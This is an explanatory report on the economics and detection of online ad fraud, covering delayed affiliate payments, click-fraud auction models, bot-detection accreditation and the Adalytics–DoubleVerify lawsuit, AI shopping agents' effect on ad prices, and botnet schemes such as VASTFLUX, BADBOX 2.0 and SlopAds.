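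A buyer can raise p by inspecting more closely or by waiting. Benjamin Edelman argued for waiting in his 2008 paper *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud*. He had spent years investigating affiliates, websites that earn commission for sending customers to a merchant. Some claimed commission on people who had never clicked their links, much as Uber's suppliers allegedly did later. When merchants caught a cheat, they withheld the current month's commission but thought they could do nothing about earlier payments. Edelman reasoned that an affiliate might as well try to cheat, because it had almost nothing to lose.

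In his example, a merchant has a 50 percent chance of catching a bad affiliate within one month and an 80 percent chance within three. With the costs and payouts above, waiting three months to pay is just enough to remove the profit. Waiting also increases the cheat's potential loss. An affiliate that earns $100 a month and gets caught in its third month keeps $200 if the merchant pays monthly. If the merchant waits three months, the affiliate gets nothing and loses the $60 it spent on the scheme.

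Edelman (2009), in *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears*, estimated that a leading affiliate network could have eliminated 71 percent of fraud by delaying payment to affiliates, without reducing its profit. The necessary delay was two to four months, according to Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud*. The 71 percent figure comes from an economic model applied to one network, and nobody had tested it by delaying payment and counting the cheating affiliates who left.

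Honest affiliates would have to wait too, and Edelman thought merchants should pay them a bonus for it. Suppose 80 honest affiliates and 20 cheats each claim $100. A merchant that pays after one month catches 10 of the cheats and loses $1,000 to the others. If it pays after three months, it catches 16 and loses $400. The two extra months cost an affiliate about $2 if it borrows at 12 percent a year, so the merchant could spend less than $170 to compensate everyone it pays and still save more than $400, even if the delay deters no cheats from applying.

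In practice, companies that pay late do not always offer a bonus. MediaPost's *120-Day Payment Term Survival Guide* describes how P&G and Mondelez extended their payment terms by about a month, to 120 days. Big brands do this so that an ad can bring in revenue before the bill is due, and it hurts firms further down the chain the most. A small publisher may not be able to borrow at 12 percent, or at all. Late payment also makes false accusations more expensive, because an honest seller that a merchant mistakes for a cheat loses three months of income instead of one.

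Delaying the advertiser's payment also may not delay the fraudster's. If an ad network pays its websites every week but waits 120 days for the advertiser's money, a fraudulent website will have been paid long before anyone complains. If the advertiser then refuses to pay, the network bears the loss, which at least gives it a reason to check its websites.

Edelman suggested paying trusted affiliates sooner than newcomers. In 2008, some networks instead based faster payment on earnings. Clickbooth normally paid monthly, but it paid weekly if an affiliate earned more than $5,000 a week. An affiliate could therefore get paid sooner by cheating more. LinkShare also paid weekly, but its program required affiliates to verify their legal name and tax number, which would make a cheat easier to pursue afterwards.

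### When a platform gains from click fraud

Advertisers often have to rely on the platform that sells the ads to detect false clicks, and that platform collects money for every one it misses. In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, suggested that the problem would correct itself, because advertisers would notice the false clicks and bid less. He called letting the fraud happen a "perfect economic solution." A year earlier Google's chief financial officer had said that click fraud could threaten the company's business model.

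Wilbur and Zhu (2009), in *Click Fraud*, worked out when each of them would be right. In their model, two advertisers bid for a single ad position on one search engine. The higher bidder wins, pays the loser's bid for each click, and can limit how many clicks it will pay for. Once the winner reaches that limit, the loser takes over the position for almost nothing.

Suppose a search term produces 100 genuine clicks, worth $100 in total to the lower bidder. The table applies the equations in the 2008 draft of Wilbur and Zhu's paper to four cases. In the two uncertain cases, there is a one-in-four chance of 100 fake clicks, and otherwise there are none.

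| Situation | Price per click | Winner's limit | Search engine's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fraud | $1.00 | None | $100 |
| Always 25 fake clicks, and both advertisers know it | $0.80 | None | $100 |
| Uncertain fraud, both advertisers value the clicks equally | $0.75 | 100 clicks | $75 |
| Uncertain fraud, the winner values the clicks at $300 | $0.875 | None | About $109 |

Schmidt's argument holds if advertisers know how much fraud to expect. If a fifth of the clicks are fake, they bid a fifth less, and everyone is as well off as before.

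When advertisers don't know, the result depends on how similarly they value the clicks. If both value them equally, the winner has little profit to spare. It refuses to pay for more than 100 clicks, because a longer stream would mean that half the clicks were fake and the average click was worth only 50 cents. The loser can then take over cheaply, which gives both advertisers less reason to bid high. The search engine loses a quarter of its revenue, so it should want to stop the fraud.

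An advertiser that values the clicks at $300 sets no limit and pays for all of them, because even if half are fake, each is worth $1.50 on average, well above the price. The lower bidder still offers 87.5 cents, since it could have protected itself with a limit if it had won. The search engine collects more than it would without fraud, and the extra money comes out of the winner's profit. Wilbur and Zhu expected this to happen in searches for a particular brand, where one company has much more to gain than its rivals. They expected the search engine to lose revenue more often in close auctions for general terms.

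The model has only one search engine, so advertisers cannot switch to a competitor with less fraud. *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* (Mungamuru and Weis, 2008) models a market of publishers, ad networks and advertisers, and concludes that networks do have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Google, which published the paper on its research site, had an obvious interest in the answer. But the two results are compatible, because a reputation for fraud hurts a platform more when its customers can leave.

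Wilbur and Zhu also considered how platforms pay the websites that carry their ads. A website that receives a share of ad revenue loses a little when its fake clicks drive down advertisers' bids, but one that receives a fixed sum per click does not, so sharing revenue should reduce fraud. The effect is small if the ads are spread over many websites, because no single site's fake clicks lower the bids much. An advertiser on 44,000 sites gets almost none of this protection. The draft suggests letting advertisers bid separately for each site, so that bad clicks on one site would lower only that site's price.

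Advertisers would still need to know which clicks were bad. A search engine cannot explain its filters in detail without teaching fraudsters how to avoid them, so advertisers have to trust that the filters are good. Wilbur and Zhu proposed that a neutral third party audit the filters.

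## Bot-detection companies and the dispute over ads shown to bots

Wilbur and Zhu wanted a neutral third party to audit search engines' click filters. The market for ad views has a rough equivalent. Advertisers and ad platforms hire companies such as HUMAN, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science to distinguish people from bots, and an industry council has accountants examine how those companies work. In March 2025 Adalytics, a firm that analyzes where ads end up, reported that ads had been reaching bots for years anyway, including bots that openly identified themselves, and DoubleVerify sued the firm.

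### Before the bid and after the ad

A detector can judge an impression before the buyer bids or after the ad has run. Before the bid, an ad platform sends details from the bid request to the detection company, or looks them up in a list that the company supplies. According to Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, HUMAN usually answers within 10 milliseconds, and DoubleVerify updates its fraud data in buying platforms about every 15 minutes. The platform then decides whether to bid. The detector may have little information, because the bid request standard recommends but does not require the device's internet address and the line of text that identifies the browser.

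After the ad has run, the detection company has better evidence. Its tag, a piece of code in the ad or on the page, collects the address and the identification line directly from the browser, and the company has time to analyze them. It can then remove bots from the count of views, but those bots have already received the ad.

Blocking bots before the bid prevents the advertiser from buying the view, but the Media Rating Council, a US nonprofit that accredits measurement companies, is wary of it. The council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains why. A fraudster whose bots stop receiving ads knows that a detector has caught them, and can alter the bots until the ads return. 3ve's operators tested internet addresses against a security company's records for a similar reason. Blocked requests may also disappear from the reports, so buyers can't see which sites attract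 the most bots.

The council therefore requires companies to filter after the ad has run and makes earlier filtering optional. As a compromise, it also lets companies show the ad to a suspected bot without counting the view, so the fraudster doesn't learn that the bot was flagged.

### What accreditation and certification cover

The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) sets the rules for companies that measure ads and submit to the council's audits. It divides invalid traffic into two classes. General invalid traffic is what a company can catch with lists and other routine checks. It includes crawlers that identify themselves and connections from known data centers. Finding sophisticated invalid traffic takes advanced analysis, evidence from several sources or human investigators. This class includes bots that pose as people, like those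 on the infected home computers in 3ve.

The classes of invalid traffic reflect how hard it is to detect, not whether anyone meant to cheat. A search engine's crawler counts as invalid because no person sees the ads it loads. A harmless crawler that hides its identity may belong in the sophisticated class.

The Media Rating Council bases accreditation on yearly audits by independent accountants, who inspect a company's code, test its controls and try out its live systems. Every accredited company must remove general invalid traffic from its counts. Detecting sophisticated invalid traffic is optional, and a company accredited for it needs a technique for each category of risk but does not have to catch everything. The council thinks a material amount very likely goes undetected.

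Accreditation also applies to particular products. In April 2025 Integral Ad Science was accredited for filtering after ads ran, but not for its pre-bid service. When the accountants audit a pre-bid service, they check that its lists are accurate and available, but not whether an ad platform acts on them or what the advertiser pays.

The Trustworthy Accountability Group's "Certified Against Fraud" seal, introduced in 2016, covers ad platforms as well as detection companies. A holder must ensure that all the ad sales it handles go through a recognized filter for both classes of invalid traffic. The filtering can happen before or after the bid (DoubleVerify, 2025). A platform can therefore show ads to a bot and keep its seal, as long as somebody removes the view from the count later.

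Accreditation and the seal both attest that a company follows an approved process. Neither tells an advertiser what share of bots the process catches.

### One million requests

Suppose an exchange receives 1 million bid requests, and 2 percent of them come from bots. A detector catches 90 percent of the bot requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the requests from people.

| | Flagged as bots | Passed as people | Total |
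|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| People | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

Although the detector correctly classifies 99 percent of people, more than a third of the visitors it flags are people, because people far outnumber bots. If only 0.2 percent of requests came from bots, about 85 percent of flagged visitors would be people. Advertisers pay for ads shown to bots that the detector misses, while publishers lose income from readers it mistakes for bots. A stricter detector shifts losses from advertisers to publishers.

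If the exchange checks its filter by running the same detector over the 972,200 requests that passed, the detector will find no bots, although 2,000 are still there. A detector that catches only 10 percent of bots would let 18,000 through and also find none when run again.

The worse detector would also make the original traffic look cleaner. It would flag 2,000 bots and 9,800 people, an apparent fraud rate of about 1.2 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for the better detector. An advertiser comparing the two reports might choose the worse detector as a result.

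For this reason, fraud rates measured by certified companies' own tools cannot show that certification works. A low rate among certified sellers could mean that few of their ads are shown to bots or that the tools miss most of the bots. A second company's tool would help only if it caught bots that the first tools missed.

A better test uses traffic that the tester knows to be fake. In 2016 Shailin Dhar, the measurement executive who doubted that prosecutions would deter fraud, bought a website, filled it with copied articles and paid for bots to visit it. According to Adalytics, Integral Ad Science's filter classified 83 percent of these bots as human. The result is a decade old and comes from one website and one supply of bots, but it measures what share of the bots the filter missed.

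### Ads shown to harmless crawlers

Adalytics also used traffic that it knew to be automated, but on a much larger scale. It obtained records from three crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically:

- HTTP Archive loads millions of pages a month to record how websites are built. It runs in Google's data centers and identifies itself as a bot. The IAB Tech Lab's list of known bots has included it since 2013.
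- URLScan.io opens suspicious pages so that security researchers can examine them safely. It often looks like an ordinary Chrome browser.
- A company that Adalytics did not name visits about seven million websites a month. Its crawler also poses as an ordinary browser and sometimes connects through home internet addresses.

Nobody built these crawlers to earn advertising money. They saved what they loaded, so Adalytics could search the records for ads. It found ads from thousands of brands, some dating back to at least 2020. In June 2023, for example, URLScan.io opened a page on msn.com and received a recruiting ad for the US Navy. The Trade Desk and Index Exchange had handled the sale, and both had announced partnerships with HUMAN to keep out bots. The ad's code also contained a label suggesting that the Navy had paid for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance.

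On some websites, Adalytics could also see how a tag that Integral Ad Science provides to publishers classified visits. In Adalytics's sample, the tag marked as human 17 percent of visits by declared bots and 77 percent of visits by undeclared bots. It marked some visits as both human and bot. In other cases it correctly recognized a bot, but the bot received an ad anyway.

The 17 percent figure is more surprising, because a company can catch a declared bot by looking it up in a list. But the figure covers only one tool in one sample. The council had not audited that tool, and the result can't be applied to Integral Ad Science's services for advertisers or to other companies' detectors.

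The study shows that ads were served to bots, because every visitor in the records was a bot. It does not measure how common this was across the market, and the crawlers' records cannot show who decided to serve an ad or whether the advertiser paid for it. Adalytics said that logs and invoices from some of its clients suggested they had been billed for ads shown to declared bots, but those records are private, so outsiders can't check them.

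Keeping ads away from declared bots seems practical. Adalytics found some publishers that consistently showed no ads to HTTP Archive, and the bid request standard recommends that both exchanges and buyers filter out known crawlers.

### The replies from DoubleVerify and the council

DoubleVerify objected first to how Adalytics had classified the bots. Adalytics called its work the largest analysis of declared bot traffic in digital advertising, but DoubleVerify counted URLScan.io in more than 90 percent of the report's examples. URLScan.io is not on the list of known bots and does not declare itself a bot by default. Its chief executive told DoubleVerify that doing so "would defeat the purpose of the tool." DoubleVerify added that nobody could check the findings about a crawler Adalytics would not name.

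It also accused Adalytics of conflating harmless crawlers with fraud. The report cited estimates of the cost of ad fraud, although none of its three crawlers was meant to commit fraud. Declared bots and known data centers account for well under 1 percent of programmatic impressions by DoubleVerify's own measurements. Declared bots fall below 0.03 percent when a client turns on its pre-bid service. DoubleVerify is testing its own detector, but that matters less here than it would for disguised bots, because declared bots are easy to recognize.

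DoubleVerify then reviewed the report's 115 examples. It found no sign of its own measurement in 62 of them, and said the code Adalytics had attributed to it came from a buying platform. It also said it had correctly detected the bot in every "eligible" example, meaning every one for which it still had complete data.

DoubleVerify's central claim was that advertisers do not pay for these views. If the pre-bid filter misses a declared bot, or the client has not switched it on, the company removes the view from the billable count afterward.

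The Media Rating Council supported much of this reply. It said that Adalytics had overlooked the parts of the council's standard that require filtering after an ad is shown and advise caution before. The council's auditors test whether accredited companies apply the list that contains HTTP Archive. DoubleVerify and HUMAN can advise against a bid, but the ad platforms decide, and they may not compare all the available information with the detector's list. An ad shown to a bot therefore does not prove that the detector failed.

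The council also noted that Adalytics competes with companies it writes about and has never submitted to an audit. But the council acknowledged that many of Adalytics' observations can be confirmed, and said it had used such reports to challenge its own requirements.

DoubleVerify was right about URLScan.io, which does not always declare itself as a bot, according to Adalytics' own description of its methods. But this does not explain the ads shown to HTTP Archive, which does declare itself. Besides, advertisers pay detection companies to find undeclared bots. DoubleVerify says it blocks URLScan.io before the bid in the great majority of cases, but its evidence comes from its own records. The council had not tested each example, and it encouraged the companies to share how they had classified the examples.

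Removing a view from a report does not by itself return any money, and the council cannot see billing. According to Tushnet, in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, DoubleVerify notifies its customers of malicious bots so that they can seek reimbursement from the publisher. Advertisers therefore have to recover money they have already spent on the most harmful traffic, and neither DoubleVerify nor the council published figures on how often they succeed.

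### The lawsuit

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025 for defamation, false advertising and several related claims. Adalytics asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its report dealt only with pre-bid services and never said that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for specific ads shown to bots, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*.

On April 27, 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang of the federal court in Maryland allowed most of the suit to proceed. He dismissed the claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relationships, because DoubleVerify had not identified a specific relationship that suffered. DoubleVerify may revise that claim and refile it.

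At this stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Chuang therefore decided only that DoubleVerify might win if it could prove its allegations. He did not decide whether the report was false, whether DoubleVerify's detection works or whether advertisers paid for ads shown to bots.

DoubleVerify did not dispute that some ads reach bots, since it claims only that its pre-bid service stops 99 percent of general invalid traffic. Its main complaint was that the report implied its customers routinely pay for ads shown to bots. Adalytics had written about invoices for ads shown to declared bots without mentioning that DoubleVerify filters views afterward. The report warned readers not to draw conclusions about fault or financial impact, but the judge found this warning too general to rule out that implication.

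The judge was also skeptical of parts of DoubleVerify's case. DoubleVerify argued that some advertisers in the report might not have turned on its pre-bid service, but it did not allege that a material number of its customers leave it off. Tushnet notes that the court found the allegations about Adalytics' intent sufficient but not "overly compelling." To win its false advertising claim, DoubleVerify will have to prove that Adalytics published the report to promote its own products, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*.

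If the case reaches discovery, as Uber's did, the two companies may have to produce the invoices and detection records that would show who is right. A settlement could keep those records private.

The audience-measurement company Nielsen has since bought DoubleVerify, completing the purchase in December 2026 at $13.60 a share (afaqs!, *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify*, 2026). DoubleVerify keeps its name, but its shares no longer trade publicly. Before the sale, a shareholder suit accused its officers and directors of keeping the company from disclosing failures to detect increasingly sophisticated bots (Ruscoe, *Ad Analytics Co.'s Brass Face Investor Suit Over Bot Traffic*, 2025). Those allegations are also unproven.

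### Who pays the detector, and who can check it

Advertisers pay DoubleVerify for each thousand ads it measures. Its revenue reached $205.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*). Adalytics explains that Integral Ad Science charges pre-bid fees only on winning bids. The company therefore earns nothing from an ad request if its filter stops the advertiser from bidding, but it collects a fee if the filter passes a bot and the bid wins.

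Detection companies also sell to publishers, who lose money when a filter rejects real readers. Both arrangements give the companies a reason to be lenient. The fear of losing advertisers gives them a reason to be strict, but only if advertisers can tell a good detector from a bad one.

The council's audits provide some of that information. The audited company pays for the audit, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The council's members review the detailed findings, but these are otherwise confidential, so an advertiser outside the council can see that a product is accredited but not how it performed in the tests.

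Outside researchers can publish what they find, but they have their own interests. Adalytics sells a competing service, and the suit shows that publishing criticism can lead to years in court. Rijo (2026), in *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*, reports that BidSwitch, which connects more than 200 ad platforms, has offered its suppliers free Adalytics audits since September 2026, giving Adalytics a route into the ad market. The audits are voluntary, so a supplier that expects to fail can decline. BidSwitch also earns money by passing along the ad space being audited.

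A neutral body could do what Dhar did by regularly sending known bots through the market without warning and publishing each company's results. The council has said it will add some of Adalytics' observations to its required tests. Publishing how often each product misses declared bots would reveal little to fraudsters, because lists of those bots are already available to the industry. Results for disguised bots would be more useful to advertisers but riskier to publish in detail.

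### When the bot is shopping for someone

All these tests are based on the assumption that a bot is not a customer. That assumption fails for an AI agent that compares running shoes for its principal. The detector may correctly indicate that no person is looking at the page, yet the visit could still end in a sale.

Suppose 100,000 of the million requests in the earlier example come from such agents and 20,000 still come from fraudulent bots. A detector that catches 90 percent of both will flag 90,000 agents and 18,000 fraudulent bots, so five out of six of the bots it flags will be working for real customers. Those flags are correct for an advertiser that wants to pay only for human attention, but a shop that uses them to block visitors will turn customers away.

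DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, argues that the industry needs to distinguish wasteful or fraudulent bots from trusted agents, and that the term "invalid traffic" is no longer sufficient (Zagorski, in *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human*). His company would benefit from selling that distinction, but the arithmetic supports his point.

Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, models what these agents do to ad prices. Let v be the value of an ad view by a person and a the share of traffic that comes from agents. Advertisers know the overall share but can't tell which visits come from agents, and they value an agent's view at zero. The price is therefore

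p = v(1 − a)

Agents create Akerlof's problem just as bots do. If agents make up 20 percent of traffic, a thousand views that would be worth $10 from people sell for $8. Unlike with bots, this can happen without anyone cheating, because each user sends an agent whenever the benefit to that user exceeds the trouble of using one, and ignores the publisher's lost ad revenue.

At $10 per thousand views, one human view earns the publisher a cent. Suppose a user gains half a cent's worth of convenience by sending an agent instead. The publisher loses the cent, so the result is a net loss unless the agent's provider earns at least half a cent from the visit. Hasan concludes that people will delegate too much, and that beyond a certain point the market for ad-funded content collapses.

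In the model, a publisher can do nothing, block agents or charge them a toll, and the toll earns it the most. Hasan also proposes a fee on each delegated visit, to make users take the publisher's loss into account. Both the toll and the fee require somebody to recognize the agents, and an agent that passes for a person would avoid the toll.

An agent's view of an ad may have some value, since the ad could influence what the agent recommends or buys. If a thousand agent views were worth $4 instead of nothing, the average price in the example would be $8.80 instead of $8. If agents identified themselves, advertisers could pay separate prices for human and agent views. In the original model, separate prices would stop sites with mostly human readers from losing money because of agents on other sites, but they would not restore publishers' total revenue, because the people who sent agents would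 still not be looking at ads.

The industry has not settled how to count these visits. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" exposure through AI agents as a gray area. The council also expects more crawlers that declare themselves, more that hide their identity and more bots that imitate human behavior. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the council plans to publish a first draft of new rules for comment in the first quarter of 2027 and a second by the middle of the year. In its July guidance, the council had expected to finish the work by early 2027.

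The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, has been working on the related question of who deserves credit when AI helps produce a sale. As of August 2026, it planned to publish a framework on November 12 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *IAB drafts AI advertising measurement framework as agents replace human clicks*). Unless the two sets of rules agree, a shoe company's sales report could count an agent's visit as a successful ad while its bot report counts the same visit as invalid traffic.

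## Infected TV boxes and phone apps: where the fraud moved

3ve hid some of its bots on infected home computers. Several of the largest ad frauds exposed since then ran on phones and TV boxes whose owners didn't know their devices were loading ads.

These schemes may reflect displacement, with fraudsters moving to new routes as the industry closed old ones. But fraudsters could also have followed advertisers' money into apps and television, or investigators could have become better at finding fraud.

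### VASTFLUX: videos behind a banner

The operators of VASTFLUX bought ads in other people's apps, so they didn't need to infect phones or publish apps of their own. *Traffic signals* (Agnese, Elizen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the operators bid for small banner slots, particularly on iPhones. When they won, the phone showed an ordinary banner, but code attached to the banner loaded up to 25 video players behind it. Each player ran one video ad after another until the slot closed. The operators paid for one banner slot and sold the hidden video ad space under the names of other apps.

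HUMAN found VASTFLUX in 2022 while looking for a different scheme. A phone in its lab was running only one app but sending bid requests in the names of dozens. At its peak, VASTFLUX produced more than 12 billion requests a day on nearly 11 million devices, using the names of more than 1,700 apps. The operators also let only certain detection companies' tags run in the hidden players, so other companies' tags collected no data there.

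HUMAN responded with three rounds of countermeasures that June and July. The operators adapted to the first, but after the second, a few days later, traffic was 92 percent below its peak. HUMAN also identified the operators and worked with the companies they had abused. The operators then shut down their servers. The requests had stopped by December 6, but HUMAN announced no arrests.

### BADBOX 2.0: infected before purchase

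The original BADBOX, identified in 2023, consisted mainly of cheap Android devices sold with malware already installed. In December 2024, Germany cut more than 30,000 of these devices off from their control servers. Shortly afterward, investigators found a botnet of more than 190,000 devices, according to SecurityWeek's *BadBox Botnet Powered by 1 Million Android Devices Disrupted*. The headline refers to the successor, BADBOX 2.0, which HUMAN exposed in March 2025 and partially disrupted with its partners.

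BADBOX 2.0 could also infect a device through apps that the owner had to download from an unofficial store during setup. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) describes how the malware's operators divided the work. One group ran the servers, and another developed the malware. A third made apps that displayed hidden ads, and a fourth used fake games to load ads in hidden browsers.

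The operators also sold access to the owners' internet connections. A residential proxy service routes a stranger's traffic through somebody's home so that it appears to come from there. The FBI (2026) warned that the owner can then appear responsible for whatever the stranger does.

Google sued 25 unnamed defendants for computer fraud and racketeering. The court issued a temporary restraining order on May 30, 2025, and a longer-lasting injunction on June 27. It ordered internet registries to give Google control of domains the botnet used. It also let Google ask hosting companies to disable the related servers and preserve records that might identify the operators. The companies had to keep the order secret until they finished.

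On June 5, between the two orders, the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) advised the public to consider disconnecting suspicious devices. Warning signs included an unfamiliar brand, a promise of free streaming and instructions to turn off Google's malware protection. Without the warning, owners had little reason to act, since an infected box could still play films.

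### Whether the botnet returned

The injunction could take domains away from the operators, but it could not remove malware from devices in millions of homes or lead to the arrest of operators who had not been named. The judge let Google ask to add new domains to the order.

The botnet did return, or part of it never stopped. In January 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) published a screenshot of what appeared to be BADBOX 2.0's control panel. The operators of another botnet, Kimwolf, had apparently broken in, and a source said they could use the panel to load their own malware onto BADBOX 2.0's devices. The site was skeptical until it traced two of the panel's email addresses to people linked to domains that HUMAN had already tied to BADBOX 2.0.

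Google also went after the companies that rented out home connections. In January 2026 it disrupted IPIDEA, a proxy network that had helped BADBOX 2.0 and other botnets, according to The Hacker News (2026). In July Google and the FBI acted against another, NetNut. SecurityWeek's *Google, FBI Disrupt NetNut Residential Proxy Network Powered by Millions of Devices* says NetNut was believed to have more than 2 million devices, infected with BADBOX 2.0 and other malware.

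On November 25, *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that BADBOX was back and generating a record 40 billion fake bid requests a day through Android TV boxes, more than three times VASTFLUX's peak.

Google had announced another takedown earlier that month. According to *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026), Google concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had put malware in more than 1.3 million TV boxes and sold criminals access to them. Google cut ties with the company and took legal action to seize the botnet's domains and servers. Experts involved expected this to cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other infected devices.

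A customer who chose a certified maker could still have bought an infected box. Videostrong was a certified Android TV manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Certified Android TV manufacturer put unauthorized backdoor in 1.3 million set-top boxes*. The FBI had listed a lack of Google certification as a warning sign, and Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) had stressed that the BadBox 2.0 devices were uncertified.

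### SlopAds: apps that cheated selectively

People had downloaded the 224 apps in SlopAds more than 38 million times from Google's official app store. Abel, Kaye and colleagues (2025), in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, found that an app behaved normally if someone had found it in the store on their own. If the person had arrived through one of the operators' own ads, the app downloaded four images that hid pieces of a program. The app then assembled the program, checked for signs that a researcher was examining it, and opened web pages that the phone's owner could not see.

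The scheme was difficult to catch because a security researcher who downloaded an app directly from the store would have seen nothing wrong. The operators could identify these direct downloads with the ordinary software that credits installs to ads.

The hidden pages were on game and news sites that the operators ran and filled with ads. The program also clicked on ads and sent each visit through several redirects to disguise where it came from. At its peak, SlopAds generated 2.3 billion bid requests a day.

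HUMAN discovered the apps after noticing odd patterns in ad traffic. Google removed them and set its malware protection to warn people who had already installed them. The operators were still trying to upload new apps while HUMAN was writing its report. HUMAN also found more than 300 domains promoting the apps, which suggested the operators planned to expand.

In May 2026 HUMAN exposed Trapdoor, a scheme that also used Android apps to load ads on sites its operators controlled. It had 455 apps with 24 million downloads and generated up to 659 million bid requests a day, according to Daily Security Review's *Trapdoor Android Ad Fraud Scheme Generated 659M Fake Bids*. Google removed those apps too.

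### NewsJunkie: the old trick on television

Spoofing also continued. In July 2026 HUMAN announced that it had disrupted NewsJunkie, a group of sellers that offered fake ad space in the names of TV apps. Some sellers each reached nearly 2 billion requests a day. Herbig, Joye and colleagues explain in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* that many streaming services insert ads on a server before the video reaches the television. Genuine requests can therefore come from a server, and a detector's code cannot run on the television to check for a viewer. Some of NewsJunkie's requests were invented on servers like these, while others came through residential proxies, which made them appear to come from homes.

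One local news app for Jacksonville, Florida, supposedly produced 42.2 billion requests in two months but had only 185 reviews. Jacksonville ranked 21st among the cities the traffic came from, well behind Houston and Phoenix.

The disclosure files should have stopped most of these sales, because the sellers were almost always missing from the apps' app-ads.txt files, the app version of ads.txt. But the sellers passed their offers through newly created intermediaries to a few established companies. The later links in the chain often matched the sellers.json files, and some buyers checked only the last seller. Some of the new intermediaries' supposed employees had profile photos that were copied from strangers or apparently made with AI.

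### Which checks the schemes could pass

The table applies the four questions from the start of the report to each scheme. "Could pass" means the fraud did not depend on a false answer to that question. For BADBOX 2.0, the table covers only the fake games.

| Scheme | Authentication | Authorization | Provenance | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VASTFLUX | Failed: used other apps' names | Failed: those apps had not approved the sales | Failed: concealed the app that really held the ad | Failed: videos were out of sight |
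| BADBOX 2.0 | Could pass: operators could sell under their sites' real names | Could pass: a site's owner chooses its sellers | Could pass: the list of sellers could be accurate | Failed: nobody saw the ads |
| SlopAds | Could pass, for the same reason | Could pass, for the same reason | Sellers could pass, but redirects hid where visits came from | Failed: nobody saw or clicked the ads |
| NewsJunkie | Failed: used false apps and devices | Failed: sellers were missing from the apps' files | Failed over the whole chain, though the last link often passed | Failed: there was no viewer |

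VASTFLUX and NewsJunkie mostly exploited poor enforcement of existing checks, and HUMAN recommended enforcing app-ads.txt after VASTFLUX. BADBOX 2.0's games and SlopAds are harder to stop because the device, its address and the website could all be real. The device's owner hadn't agreed to let it load the ads, and none of the disclosure files records whether an owner has agreed.

A newer defense, device attestation, uses cryptography to show that a request came from genuine TV hardware. It could expose requests that NewsJunkie invented on a server. It would do less against malware on a genuine box, especially if the manufacturer had installed the malware.

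### Did closing one route open another?

The best evidence for displacement comes from cases where investigators tracked the same operators. 3ve's operators turned to less famous websites after ads.txt spread. In 2024 HUMAN blocked Konfety, a fraud that used counterfeit versions of real apps, and the fraud's operators moved almost immediately to ad networks that HUMAN did not protect, according to PPC Land (2026). HUMAN has a commercial interest in this account, which implies that the unprotected networks should become its customers. But the account is plausible, because the operators could keep their apps and change only where they sold the ads.

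A countermeasure can also destroy much of a scheme without moving it elsewhere. Daily requests from Camu, a Brazilian operation that made money from piracy sites, fell 96 percent over nine months, from 2.5 billion to about 100 million. The figures don't cover what the operators did next.

Ads.txt may have made infecting devices and sending bots to purpose-built websites relatively more attractive to fraudsters, but both methods are older than ads.txt. 3ve was using infected home computers in December 2015, well over a year before ads.txt was introduced. Setting up a website and sending bots to it, as the operators of SlopAds did, is older still. This timing counts against the simplest version of displacement, in which ads.txt drove fraudsters from fake websites to real devices.

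Fraudsters also kept using the older method of impersonating TV apps. Before VASTFLUX, an operation called PARETO had used almost a million infected phones to impersonate more than 6,000 TV apps, according to HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence and Research Team*. NewsJunkie was still impersonating TV apps in 2026. In July of that year, Bitsight's *The Fuyao Enterprise* described TV boxes that posed as phones and clicked ads on thousands of websites with AI-generated content. The boxes also relayed strangers' traffic, but never while committing ad fraud. Krebs on Security (2026) summarized their schedule as proxy when the TV is on and ad fraud when it is off.

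Fraudsters may also have moved because streaming offered more money. TV ads sell for much more than website ads, and advertisers have been moving their budgets to streaming, so fraudsters would have had a reason to follow even if nobody had tried to stop spoofing on the web. The disclosed cases therefore support the conclusion that some operators moved when a particular defense hurt them, but they don't show that new fraud replaced all the fraud that defenses prevented.

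### Why the totals don't settle it

Nobody has a reliable figure for total fraud, so we can't tell whether the defenses reduced it or only moved it. If the total stayed level while spoofing on the web fell, displacement would be a good explanation.

Detectors can count only what they catch. If F is the true rate of fraud and d is the share that detectors catch, the reported rate is

M = dF

If the reported fraud rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent, actual fraud may have risen, stayed the same or fallen. It may have doubled from 4 to 8 percent while detectors kept catching half of it. It may have stayed at 5 percent while the share caught rose from 40 to 80 percent. Or it may have halved from 10 to 5 percent while the share caught rose from 20 to 80 percent.

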